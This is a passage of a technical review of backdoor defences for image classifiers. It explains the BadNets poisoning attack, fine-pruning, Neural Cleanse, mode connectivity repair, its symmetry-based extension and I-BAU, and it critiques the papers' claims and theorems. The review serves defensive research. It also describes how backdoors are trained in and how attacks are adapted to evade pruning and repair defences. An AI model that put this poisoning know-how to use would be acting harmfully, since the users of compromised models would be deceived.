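# Mode connectivity repair and I-BAU: removing backdoors from trained neural networks by optimization

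## What a backdoor is, and how researchers tried to remove one before 2020

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance when the trigger is present. The danger arises because training a large network takes a great deal of computing, so many users download a trained one or pay someone else to train it. They cannot easily tell from the network's weights, which are millions of numbers, how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

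Researchers have proposed many ways to remove a backdoor from existing weights without retraining from scratch, which is called purification. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed mode connectivity repair, which trains a curve between two models and uses a model from the curve's interior as the repaired one. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), which treats removal as a minimax problem in which the defender looks for the most damaging trigger and adjusts the weights to minimize the damage. Both methods grew out of work on image classifiers and respond to weaknesses in remedies from a few years earlier.

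### The BadNets attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the field's standard attack. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small pattern to each copy, changes the copies' labels and trains the network on the enlarged set. The poison ratio is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the pattern. On photographs of stop signs, they used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note.

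Wang, Yao and colleagues built a simple backdoor in *Neural Cleanse*, a later defence paper. They stamped a 4 × 4 pixel white square on the bottom right corner of MNIST digits and gave every stamped image the same target label, whatever digit it showed. Depending on the task, they altered 10% to 20% of the training images. The trained network classified 98.54% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 98.88% for a network with no backdoor. When the white square was present, the network gave the target label 99.9% of the time.

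Ordinary testing misses this because the test images have no white square on them. A buyer may hold back some labelled images and accept the delivered network if it classifies enough of them correctly, and the backdoored network passes this test. Across 90 MNIST attacks, one for every ordered pair of digits, Gu and colleagues found that the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell slightly. They concluded that "validation testing alone is *not* sufficient". The buyer also cannot try every possible trigger, because a 4 × 4 patch in 256 shades of grey has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible fillings, and triggers can also vary in size, shape and position.

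The attack also works on physical objects. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored network labelled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### What the defender has, and how to score a repair

Mode connectivity repair and I-BAU make nearly the same assumptions about the defender. She has a trained model and can read and change every weight. She also has a small set of clean data, which Zhao and colleagues call "bonafide" data. These are trusted examples with correct labels and no triggers. She does not know what the trigger looks like or which label the attacker chose. Zhao and colleagues consider a user who only suspects that a downloaded model is poisoned, while Zeng and colleagues assume that it is.

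The problem is interesting only when the clean set is small, because with enough trusted data the defender would train a new network and throw the suspect one away. Zhao and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 2,500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 50% accuracy, whereas the same architecture reaches about 88% with the full training set.

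Two numbers describe how well a repair has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label, so the defender wants it low. Both are needed because a useless model can also have a low ASR. A model that guesses at random among ten classes gives the attacker's label only about 10% of the time, but its clean accuracy is also about 10%. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network from scratch on only 50 clean images, its ASR was 2.1%, lower than many serious defences achieve, but its clean accuracy was 20%.

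A low ASR also does not show whether the repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. It may recognize the stop sign again, or it may give a wrong answer other than the attacker's target. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore also report robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly.

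### Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse

The simplest remedy is fine-tuning, in which the defender keeps training the suspect model on her clean data and hopes that the backdoor fades. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explained why this often fails. Backdoored networks tend to have some neurons that respond to the trigger but are inactive on clean images. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the output on the training examples, so fine-tuning on clean images barely changes the weights of those neurons.

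Fine-pruning attacks the silent neurons directly. The defender runs clean images through the network, records how active each neuron is on average, and deletes neurons from the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local features), starting with the quietest. She stops when accuracy on clean images drops below a threshold she has set, then fine-tunes what is left. Liu and colleagues tried both remedies on three backdoored systems, with these attack success rates:

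| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

The traffic-sign attack counts any wrong label as a success, which makes the attacker's job easier and partly explains the 29%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. But pruning works only if the backdoor uses separate neurons from those that handle clean images, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid separating them. Their "pruning-aware" attack trains the backdoor into the neurons that handle clean images and leaves the idle ones as decoys, so pruning alone fails. Fine-tuning after pruning still helped, because the shared neurons respond to clean data, but the traffic-sign attack kept a 37% success rate. Zeng and colleagues later argued that neither remedy strikes a good balance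 between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy, because neither uses any information about what a trigger might look like.

Results for plain fine-tuning vary widely between studies. In the table, it erases the face-recognition backdoor completely. Wang and colleagues, however, tested four networks carrying the white square and found that the ASR stayed between 93% and 96% after one pass over clean images. Liu and colleagues trained for longer, until the network stopped improving, but the amount of training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Wu and colleagues found that the poison ratio also matters and that, unexpectedly, heavily poisoned models can be easier to clean. In one attack that they examined closely, the model with a 5% poison ratio already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so further training had little to correct and barely changed the network.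 With a 10% ratio, the figure was 92%, and fine-tuning changed the network far more. Any claim that fine-tuning does or does not remove backdoors therefore needs to include the attack, the poison ratio and the amount of training.

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, first tries to find the trigger. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the network classify clean images of every other class as that label. The search adjusts a pattern and a mask, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and it penalizes large masks. If the patch for one label is far smaller than the rest, that label is probably the attacker's target and the patch approximates the trigger. The defender then stamps the patch on some of her clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the network so that it unlearns the association. This lowered the ASR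 on the four white-square networks from above 97% to below 7%. Fine-tuning used a tenth of the original training data for three of the networks and all of it for the fourth, where data were scarce.

The method is slow because the defender runs one search per label. A face-recognition network with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor, although a shortcut reduced this by three quarters. The method also relies on the trigger being small and the attacker targeting few labels. On traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, it could not detect a square trigger larger than 14 × 14. The comparison between labels also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels were under attack, because small patches were no longer unusual.

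Zeng and colleagues cite this last weakness as a reason for a new approach, but they slightly overstate it when they say that such methods become ineffective when the attacker targets many classes. When Wang and colleagues put a backdoor on all 43 labels, they could still reconstruct the triggers, and unlearning every one of them reduced the average ASR to 2.83%. The step that identifies infected labels failed, but a defender can skip it by patching every label, which takes more computation.

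### Mode connectivity

Liu and colleagues also pointed to a limit of fine-tuning that is unrelated to silent neurons. Fine-tuning continues training from weights that the attacker selected, and training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. If a nearby set of weights has low loss on clean data and still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning can settle there. Liu and colleagues suggested first adding random noise to the weights to move the model away from the attacker's starting point. When Zhao and colleagues added noise without any fine-tuning afterwards, one CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy fell to 21%, and its ASR was still 97%. Defenders want to move far from the attacker's weights without losing clean accuracy, and a 2018 discovery about ordinary networks, made for quite different reasons, suggested how to do this.

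Every possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss can be pictured as the height of the ground at that point. Training ends at a low point, or mode. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) showed that a path of low error can connect two modes. They trained two copies of VGG-16, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, and each copy misclassified about 7% of test images. At the middle of the straight line between them, the error was 90%, no better than guessing, which was good evidence for the usual picture of modes in separate valleys. But along a gently curved path between the same two networks, the test error never exceeded 7.01%.

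Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing. They used a technique from molecular physics that places a chain of models between two trained networks and moves each one toward lower loss, at right angles to the chain. For deep networks on CIFAR-10, test error along the paths rose by at most half a percentage point. They proposed that the low points belong to "a single connected manifold of low loss" rather than to separate valleys. This finding is experimental, with no general proof, and it holds best for wide, deep networks. Paths between the small one-layer networks they tried had noticeable bumps. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later extended the idea from curves to low-loss regions of several dimensions that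 connect many models.

Mode connectivity repair uses one of Garipov and colleagues' curves, the quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two trained networks, and θ is a third complete set of weights that bends the curve. The formula gives w₁ at t = 0, w₂ at t = 1, and the weights of a full, usable network at every value in between.

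As an example with only two weights, let w₁ = (0, 0), w₂ = (2, 0) and θ = (1, 2). At t = 0.1, the coefficients of w₁, θ and w₂ are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, which puts the model at (0.20, 0.36). At t = 0.5, they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which puts it at (1, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between the two networks is (1, 0). If the loss is high around that point, the curve goes around it. θ bends the curve towards itself, but the curve never reaches it.

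Training the curve means finding a θ that keeps the loss low all the way along. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a value of t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Compute the weights φ(t) and run a batch of training examples through that network.
3. Work out the loss and its gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest.
4. Multiply the gradient by 2t(1 − t), the share that θ has in the mix, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

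The endpoints w₁ and w₂ stay fixed. In the toy case, a draw of t = 0.1 passes on 18% of the gradient to θ and t = 0.5 passes on half, so models near the middle shape the curve most. Garipov and colleagues report that a pass over the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training. Different runs can find different paths between the same two networks. In two runs that used a path with a single corner instead of the smooth curve, the corner ended up in clearly different places.

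Garipov and colleagues also saved a series of models from a single training run, a short distance apart, and found that the loss stayed low on the straight lines between consecutive ones, so connecting them didn't require a curve. A region where straight lines between good models stay at low loss is called a loss basin. Networks trained from separate random starts generally lie in different basins, but a model and its fine-tuned copy may well share one, since fine-tuning takes small steps and tends to end near where it began.

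A low-loss path helps a defender only if the models along it really differ from those at the ends. Some trivial paths rescale the weights without changing any prediction, and a backdoor would survive on those. Garipov and colleagues checked for this by combining the predictions of an endpoint with those of a second model further along the path. From about t = 0.4 onwards, the pair made as few errors as two independently trained networks combined, so the interior models had learned something different from the endpoint. Their training kept the loss low only on ordinary images and did not constrain how an interior model treats an image with a white square in the corner.

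## 2020: repairing a model by moving along a curve in weight space

Zhao and colleagues built a defence on that gap. If only clean images decide where the curve runs, nothing in the training preserves the backdoor, so a model partway along may have lost it. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) starts from two trained networks of the same architecture, both of which may carry a backdoor, and has three steps:

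1. The defender fixes the two sets of weights as the endpoints w₁ and w₂ of the Bézier curve.
2. She trains the bend θ on her clean images, making 100 passes over them.
3. She picks a value of t between 0 and 1, computes the weights φ(t) and keeps that one network.

The defender never searches for the trigger or the target label, so MCR doesn't depend on the trigger being small or on the attacker targeting few labels. The network she keeps is as large and as fast as the ones she started with. MCR requires a second model, which is awkward because most people who download a network have only one. They can use a version of MCR that needs only one, but it works less well.

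### Choosing a point without seeing the backdoor

The backdoor is intact at both ends of the curve, and clean accuracy falls towards the middle. Accuracy falls even between untampered models. When Zhao and colleagues connected two such VGG networks for CIFAR-10 using 1,000 clean images, accuracy along the curve dropped by up to 10 percentage points, and with 2,500 images it dropped by up to 5. The worst model was usually near t = 0.5, the point farthest from both endpoints. The defender therefore wants to move just far enough along the curve to remove the backdoor, but she cannot measure the attack success rate without the trigger.

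Zhao and colleagues suggest that she give up some clean accuracy. If she can measure accuracy on a full test set, she should choose a model that scores 6 points below the endpoint. If she has only her small clean set, she should use five-fold cross-validation. She splits the images into five groups, trains the curve on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every group has been the test group. They allow a drop of 10 points in this case because the estimate is noisier. They advise against cross-validation with 50 images, which would leave ten in each test group.

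Lost accuracy only roughly indicates distance from the attacker's weights, and it does not directly measure the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues chose an allowance of 6 points after looking at curves for attacks whose ASR they could see. A defender facing a different kind of trigger cannot be sure that the same allowance is enough.

Their main results do not follow the rule either. The results use one value of t for each pairing of network and dataset, between 0.1 and 0.7, regardless of the number of clean images. For VGG on CIFAR-10, t is 0.1. With 2,500 images that model scored 88%, above the 85% of the nearby endpoint, so under the rule the defender would have moved further along the curve. With 50 images it scored 63%, 22 points below the endpoint, so under either version of the rule she would have stopped earlier, where the backdoor may still be active.

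### Results on a patch trigger

The experiments used two architectures, VGG and a 26-layer ResNet (a design in which blocks of layers add their output to their input), and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. The trigger was a white block at the bottom right of the image. Zhao and colleagues trained both endpoint models on the same training set, in which 10% of the images were poisoned. They took the clean images from the standard test set and measured the results on 5,000 other test images.

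They report the share of triggered images on which the attack fails, so their figures need converting. A failure rate of 0.07% at one CIFAR-10 VGG endpoint means an ASR of 99.93%, and 2% at the other endpoint means 98%. After repair, the same measure compares with plain fine-tuning as follows:

| Network and dataset | Clean images | MCR: clean accuracy | MCR: ASR | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: ASR |
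|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 87% | 0.6% | 85% | 0.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77% | 2.3% | 83% | 20% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 50 | 82% | 16% | 76% | 60% |
| VGG, SVHN | 50 | 75% | 22% | 77% | 61% |

MCR's advantage over fine-tuning varies by row. For VGG on CIFAR-10, both methods remove the backdoor equally well, but MCR keeps more clean accuracy. For ResNet on SVHN with 250 images, both keep 89% accuracy, but fine-tuning leaves the attack working on 63% of triggered images. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning kept more clean accuracy than MCR at every size below 2,500 images, although it also left far more of the backdoor. Those accuracy results contradict Zhao and colleagues' claim that MCR "consistently maintains superior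 accuracy on clean data". Fifty images are also not always enough for MCR, as the 16% and 22% on SVHN show.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the repaired models label triggered images correctly. Away from the ends of the curve, the error on triggered images, measured against their true labels, varied in roughly the same way as the error on clean images. The repaired models mostly classified triggered images by their content again.

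The method was also fairly stable. Over ten runs on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with different random starts and learning rates (the size of each training step), accuracy at the chosen point had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points with 2,500 images and 1.9 with 50. Fine-tuning was more sensitive to the learning rate. On VGG with 1,000 images, a low rate kept more clean accuracy than MCR but left the ASR at about 40%, while a higher rate removed the backdoor faster but lowered accuracy. A defender who cannot measure the ASR has no good way to choose between the two rates.

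Pruning did badly, leaving an ASR of 43% on the CIFAR-10 VGG even with 2,500 images. But the method tested was not Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning. It was one meant for shrinking networks, which removes the filters that matter least to the output. Zhao and colleagues tested neither fine-pruning nor Neural Cleanse, so their comparison doesn't show how MCR ranks against the strongest remedies of the time.

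The 2020 paper also tests an attacker who knows about the defence but cannot tamper with the clean data. With 2,500 images, MCR still reached 90% clean accuracy and a 3.8% attack success rate, compared with 88% clean accuracy and a 4.1% attack success rate for fine-tuning.

### Two explanations and their limits

Zhao and colleagues offer two analyses of why a curve between two backdoored networks passes through networks with no working backdoor. The first extends their random-noise test to 1,000 noisy versions of a backdoored model, with the noise for each weight scaled to the difference between the curve's two endpoints. These models did as badly as those in the earlier test, so a good model is hard to find by chance.

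That rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the curve is responsible. Fine-tuning on clean images isn't a random search either, and for VGG on CIFAR-10 it reached nearly the same ASR without a curve. The noisy models are also not closely comparable to the repaired one, because the noise moved each model about as far as the distance between the endpoints, while the repaired model at t = 0.1 still takes 81% of its mix directly from one endpoint.

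The second analysis concerns input gradients, which describe how a model's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a given image, Zhao and colleagues compared the input gradient of a model on the curve with those of the two endpoints. The gradients differed more on triggered images than on clean ones. The researchers argue that two models with the same loss on an image and similar gradients around it will behave alike near that image. The interior models therefore resemble the endpoints on clean data but differ from them on triggered data.

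This describes the repair again more than it explains the cause. The ASR had already shown that the interior models respond differently to triggered images, so one would expect their gradients to differ too. The argument also assumes that the loss on each image stays constant along the curve. Mode connectivity supports this for clean images, but if the repair works, the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, must rise. Neither analysis explains why training without triggered images should move the curve away from the backdoor, or when it might fail to.

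### Starting from a single model

A defender with only one suspect model has to make the second endpoint. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on 2,000 clean images for 100 passes, then trained a curve between the original and the copy. In their CIFAR-10 example, where they trained the curve on 250 images, the attack success rate (ASR) reached zero at t = 0.25.

But the fine-tuned copy already ignored the trigger, and its clean accuracy was higher than the model's at t = 0.25, so the defender would have done better to keep the copy and skip the curve. The curve is worth training only if it helps when fine-tuning has failed, and in that case both endpoints still carry the backdoor and probably lie close together. Zhao and colleagues recommend the one-model version when two suspect models are very close in weight space, although a fine-tuned copy may also be close to its original.

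Research on ordinary networks gives reason to worry about this. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box whose position revealed the label. The networks came to rely on the box, much as a backdoored network relies on its trigger. Quadratic curves could connect them at low loss to networks trained without the box, though straight lines could not, so models on the same low-loss curve can work in different ways. Low-loss straight lines often do connect fine-tuned networks to their originals, and Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the reliance on such a cue.

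In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) fine-tuned networks carrying four different backdoors. They used all the clean data they had, so a shortage of images could not explain a failure. They then computed the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. For three of the attacks the loss stayed low the whole way, so the backdoor still worked after fine-tuning. When they continued along the same line past the fine-tuned model, the ASR dropped substantially and clean performance hardly changed, which showed that fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

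The exception was BadNets, the fixed patch attack, which fine-tuning did escape. Zhao and colleagues used only this kind of trigger. Their one-model example may have looked successful because its first step could remove the backdoor they had picked.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, extended the diagnosis from the straight line to MCR's curve. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by SSBA, a backdoor attack that hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. They then connected this network to a slightly fine-tuned copy. The loss on triggered images stayed low all along the curve, so every model on it kept the backdoor. They attribute this to the two endpoints sharing a loss basin.

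The way the curve is trained may explain why MCR succeeds with two models and fails with one. Training starts with θ halfway between the endpoints. When the endpoints share a basin, the clean loss there is already low, so training on clean images moves θ very little and the curve stays near the straight line. Between two independently trained networks, the midpoint usually has high loss, so training must move θ much further to find a low-loss curve, using only clean data. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues isolate this cause in an experiment.

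A fine-tuned copy of a backdoored model does not always lie in the same loss basin as the original. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that purified models with a low ASR lie in a different basin. This is little help to MCR, because if fine-tuning has moved the copy to another basin and lowered its ASR, the defender can already use the copy.

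### Moving the copy to another basin

Peng and colleagues propose creating a distant second endpoint without training one. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), relies on the arbitrary order of neurons within a layer. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes.

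A network with one input and two neurons shows how much this can matter. Each neuron passes on a positive signal and blocks a negative one. The first has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1, so the network outputs whatever number comes in. Swapping the neurons gives another network that does the same. But the average of the two networks has all its weights at zero, so it outputs zero for every input.

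One round of TSC goes as follows:

1. Copy the suspect network and reorder the neurons in each layer so that, on clean images, their activations match the original's as badly as possible. The copy still has the backdoor but should now lie in another basin.
2. Train a Bézier curve between the original and the copy on clean data, and take the model at t = 0.4. The loss on triggered images rises sharply on this curve, but the clean loss rises too.
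3. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original's as closely as possible, which brings it back to the original's basin.
4. Train a second curve, from the original to the realigned model, and again take the model at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the lost clean accuracy, while the loss on triggered images stays higher than on MCR's curve.
5. Fine-tune the result briefly and use it as the suspect network in the next round.

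Finding the best or worst ordering for a layer is a standard assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and a well-known algorithm solves it exactly. Training the curves takes most of the computation. For ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues recommend three rounds, with 200 passes over the clean data for each curve, or 1,200 passes in total, compared with 100 in the original MCR experiments. One round was enough for some attacks at a 10% poison ratio, but at 1% they needed all three to deal with every attack. The full procedure brought the ASR below 15% in all their tests but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. A defender who wrongly suspects a backdoor also loses accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network without one went from 93.1% to 91.1%.

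They support the design with a theorem about the average loss along a curve. Take an endpoint A and a second endpoint B, and let B̂ be B with its neurons reordered to match A's as closely as possible and B′ be B reordered to match as badly as possible. Under certain assumptions, the average losses on the three curves have upper bounds U that satisfy

U(A, B̂) ≤ U(A, B) ≤ U(A, B′).

The proof bounds, layer by layer, how far the activations of a model between the endpoints can differ from those of the endpoints. This bound grows with the difference between the two endpoints' activations, so the less closely they match, the looser the bound on the loss.

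The abstract overstates this result as a proof that TSC "amplifies the loss on poisoned samples". The theorem only compares upper bounds on the loss. If one curve's loss is at most 5 and another's is at most 10, both losses could still be 0.1, and the backdoor would work on both. The theorem also assumes that the curves' bends have equal size in every layer, which training does not guarantee. Finally, the defender picks the reordering that gives the worst match on clean images, but the relevant bound is for triggered images. That reordering probably separates the networks on triggered images too, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

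The measurements are better evidence than the bound. On the SSBA network, where the backdoor had survived all along MCR's curve, the loss on triggered images rose steeply along TSC's first curve. Peng and colleagues also tested an attack designed to defeat TSC, in which the attacker trains a whole curve on poisoned data, including the network at one end and its reordered copy at the other, so that the backdoor works all along it. Using the defender's clean images, TSC found a different curve with a much higher loss on triggered images. Across eight such attacks on CIFAR-10, the final ASR was at most 7.3%.

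## 2022: I-BAU treats removal as a minimax problem

Mode connectivity repair and TSC train the network on ordinary clean images without trying to find the trigger. Like the earlier Neural Cleanse, Zeng and colleagues' I-BAU does search for the trigger, but it doesn't search one label at a time.

### One trigger for every image

Let δ be a candidate trigger, a set of numbers that the defender adds to an image's pixels. Let θ now stand for all of the network's weights, rather than the bend of a curve. I-BAU tries to solve

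min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

H is the average loss on n clean images xᵢ, with correct labels yᵢ, after the defender adds the same trigger δ to every image. ‖δ‖ measures the size of the trigger, and C is the largest size the defender considers. The inner problem is to find the trigger that maximizes H for the current weights, and the outer problem is to find the weights that make this maximum as small as possible.

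I-BAU's minimax problem closely resembles adversarial training, the standard defence against small changes that fool a network on individual images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the maximum inside the average, so every image gets its own worst δ. Zeng and colleagues put it outside, so all images share one δ, because a backdoor trigger has to work on many images. Suppose one change fools the network only on image A, another fools it only on image B, and the loss is 1 when the network is fooled and 0 otherwise. Adversarial training uses the worst change for each image, so the average loss is 1. I-BAU uses the same change on both, so the average is 1/2. The network has less to defend against, so it should lose less clean accuracy.

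The defender does not know the attacker's target label, so the inner search raises the loss on the correct label instead of steering images towards a particular wrong one. One search therefore covers every possible target.

Zeng and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as a special case that solves the two problems separately, because it does not repeat its search after fine-tuning changes the weights. This description is slightly imprecise, since Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that produces a given label rather than the most damaging change of limited size.

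### Why simple alternation was erratic

The obvious way to solve the problem is to find the worst trigger, update the weights against it, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this with an existing method for finding universal perturbations, which are fixed changes that each cause errors on most images. In 20 runs against the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR varied widely between runs and fell slowly and unevenly within a run.

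They partly blame the search method. For each image in turn, the algorithm in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) finds the smallest extra change that pushes the already perturbed image into another class, and adds it to the running total. Changes for different images can partly cancel each other out.

Zeng and colleagues also question how adversarial training updates the weights. It holds δ fixed while computing the gradient for the weights, although the worst δ would shift as the weights move. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when δ is the exact maximizer, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient with δ held fixed. They object that a practical search does not reach the exact maximum, and that the theorem "only holds for convex loss functions".

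They are right that the shortcut requires the maximum but wrong that it requires convexity. In the standard version of the theorem, given by Mądry and colleagues, the set of permitted changes must be compact, such as a ball of radius C, and the loss must be differentiable in the weights, with a continuous gradient. If a single δ attains the maximum, the shortcut is exact whether or not the loss is convex. Some versions do assume convexity. The one in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires a function that is convex in the weights but not necessarily differentiable, and it gives a set of subgradients instead of one gradient.

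Mądry and colleagues also argue that if the search ends at a local maximum, the shortcut still reduces the worst loss within the region around that point. Their argument doesn't cover a search that stops before it reaches any maximum, and I-BAU could help in that case.

### The hypergradient

Let δ(θ) be the trigger that the inner search returns when the weights are θ. Changing the weights alters the loss H(δ(θ), θ) directly, and also alters it by changing which trigger the search returns. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

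∇₂H + (∇δ)ᵀ ∇₁H.

The direct term, ∇₂H, is the gradient of H with respect to the weights, with the trigger held fixed. Simple alternation uses only this term. I-BAU adds the correction (∇δ)ᵀ ∇₁H, where ∇₁H is the gradient of H with respect to the trigger and ∇δ, the response Jacobian, measures how much each entry of the trigger would shift after a small change in each weight.

To calculate ∇δ, Zeng and colleagues assume that the search has reached a point where ∇₁H = 0. If this stays true as the weights change, then the derivative of ∇₁H along the way must also be zero:

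∇₁²H · ∇δ + ∇²₁₂H = 0, so ∇δ = −(∇₁²H)⁻¹ ∇²₁₂H.

Here ∇₁²H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the trigger, and ∇²₁₂H contains the mixed derivatives with respect to the trigger and the weights. Putting this ∇δ into the full gradient gives the implicit hypergradient.

A problem with one weight and a one-number trigger shows what the correction does. Let

H = θδ − δ²/2 + θ²/2.

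The derivative with respect to δ is θ − δ, so the worst trigger is δ = θ. The loss there is θ², and its gradient is 2θ, which is 4 at θ = 2. Now suppose that the search stops halfway, at δ = 1:

- The direct term is δ + θ = 3.
- The second derivative in δ is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the response Jacobian is 1.
- ∇₁H is θ − δ = 1, so the correction is 1 × 1 = 1.

The total is 4, which is the gradient of the fully solved problem. Simple alternation would have used 3. If the search finishes and reaches δ = 2, the direct term is already 4 and the correction is zero.

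The correction therefore matters only when the inner search is unfinished, but its formula assumes that the search has finished. This assumption is harmless in the example because the second derivatives are the same everywhere. In a neural network they change with δ, so the formula is approximate. Zeng and colleagues defend it by analogy with other optimization methods, which still work with inaccurate second derivatives. The formula also leaves out the size limit. If the best permitted trigger lies at ‖δ‖ = C, ∇₁H need not be zero there.

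One round of I-BAU goes as follows:

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take gradient steps on δ to raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping ‖δ‖ within C.
3. Compute the direct term at the resulting δ.
4. Estimate the correction.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the sum.

The response Jacobian is far too large to compute in full. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so the Jacobian would have about 36 billion entries. I-BAU instead uses a few steps of an iterative solver (five in the experiments) to find a vector v that roughly satisfies ∇₁²H · v = ∇₁H. The correction is then −(∇²₁₂H)ᵀ v. Standard deep-learning software can multiply these matrices by a vector without building them.

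*On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) compares this technique with differentiating through every step of the inner search. Differentiating through every step usually requires storing the search's whole path, while the implicit technique needs only the final δ, so it uses much less memory.

When Zeng and colleagues repeated the BadNets test with I-BAU, a single round stopped the attack, and the ASR fell more smoothly within each run. But I-BAU uses a different search for the trigger than the erratic method and also adds the correction, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the correction.

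### What the theorems assume

Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated hypergradient, which shrinks as the inner search takes more steps. They adapt it from Grazzi and colleagues, whose analysis requires the inner problem to have a unique solution. The theorem assumes that H is strongly convex in δ, but this must be a sign error, because the inner search is for a maximum. H would need to be strongly concave, curving downwards everywhere, to have a single peak. A network's loss doesn't have this shape in general. I-BAU can still run when the condition fails, but the bound is no longer guaranteed. Even an accurate hypergradient doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears.

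Two more theorems concern generalization, or how often a trigger of size up to C will fool the network on new images if the network resists all such triggers on the clean set. They assume that the clean and new images come from the same distribution and that the weights are bounded. For linear models, the error is at most the error on the clean set plus terms that shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of clean images. One of these terms is 3√(ln(1/ξ)/2n), where ξ is the chance that the bound fails. At 95% confidence, this term adds about 5 percentage points with 5,000 clean images and 37 points with 100, so the bound guarantees little when clean images are scarce.

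A bigger problem is that the bound for neural networks does not show what Zeng and colleagues conclude from it, that more clean data lead to better generalization. One of its constants, a₁, grows in proportion to √n. This cancels the 1/√n that would otherwise tighten the bound, and the remaining logarithms make it slightly looser as n grows. Their experiment supports the conclusion better. On a ResNet-18 backdoored with a watermark trigger, the gap between training and test error after repair fell from 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images to 0.35 with 5,000.

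### Results on seven triggers

The main experiments tested a small VGG network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The poison ratio was 20%, the defender had 5,000 clean images, and C was 10. The seven triggers included the BadNets white square, a blended picture of Hello Kitty, a smooth pattern, and a "Trojan" watermark that the attacker optimizes to activate the backdoor strongly.

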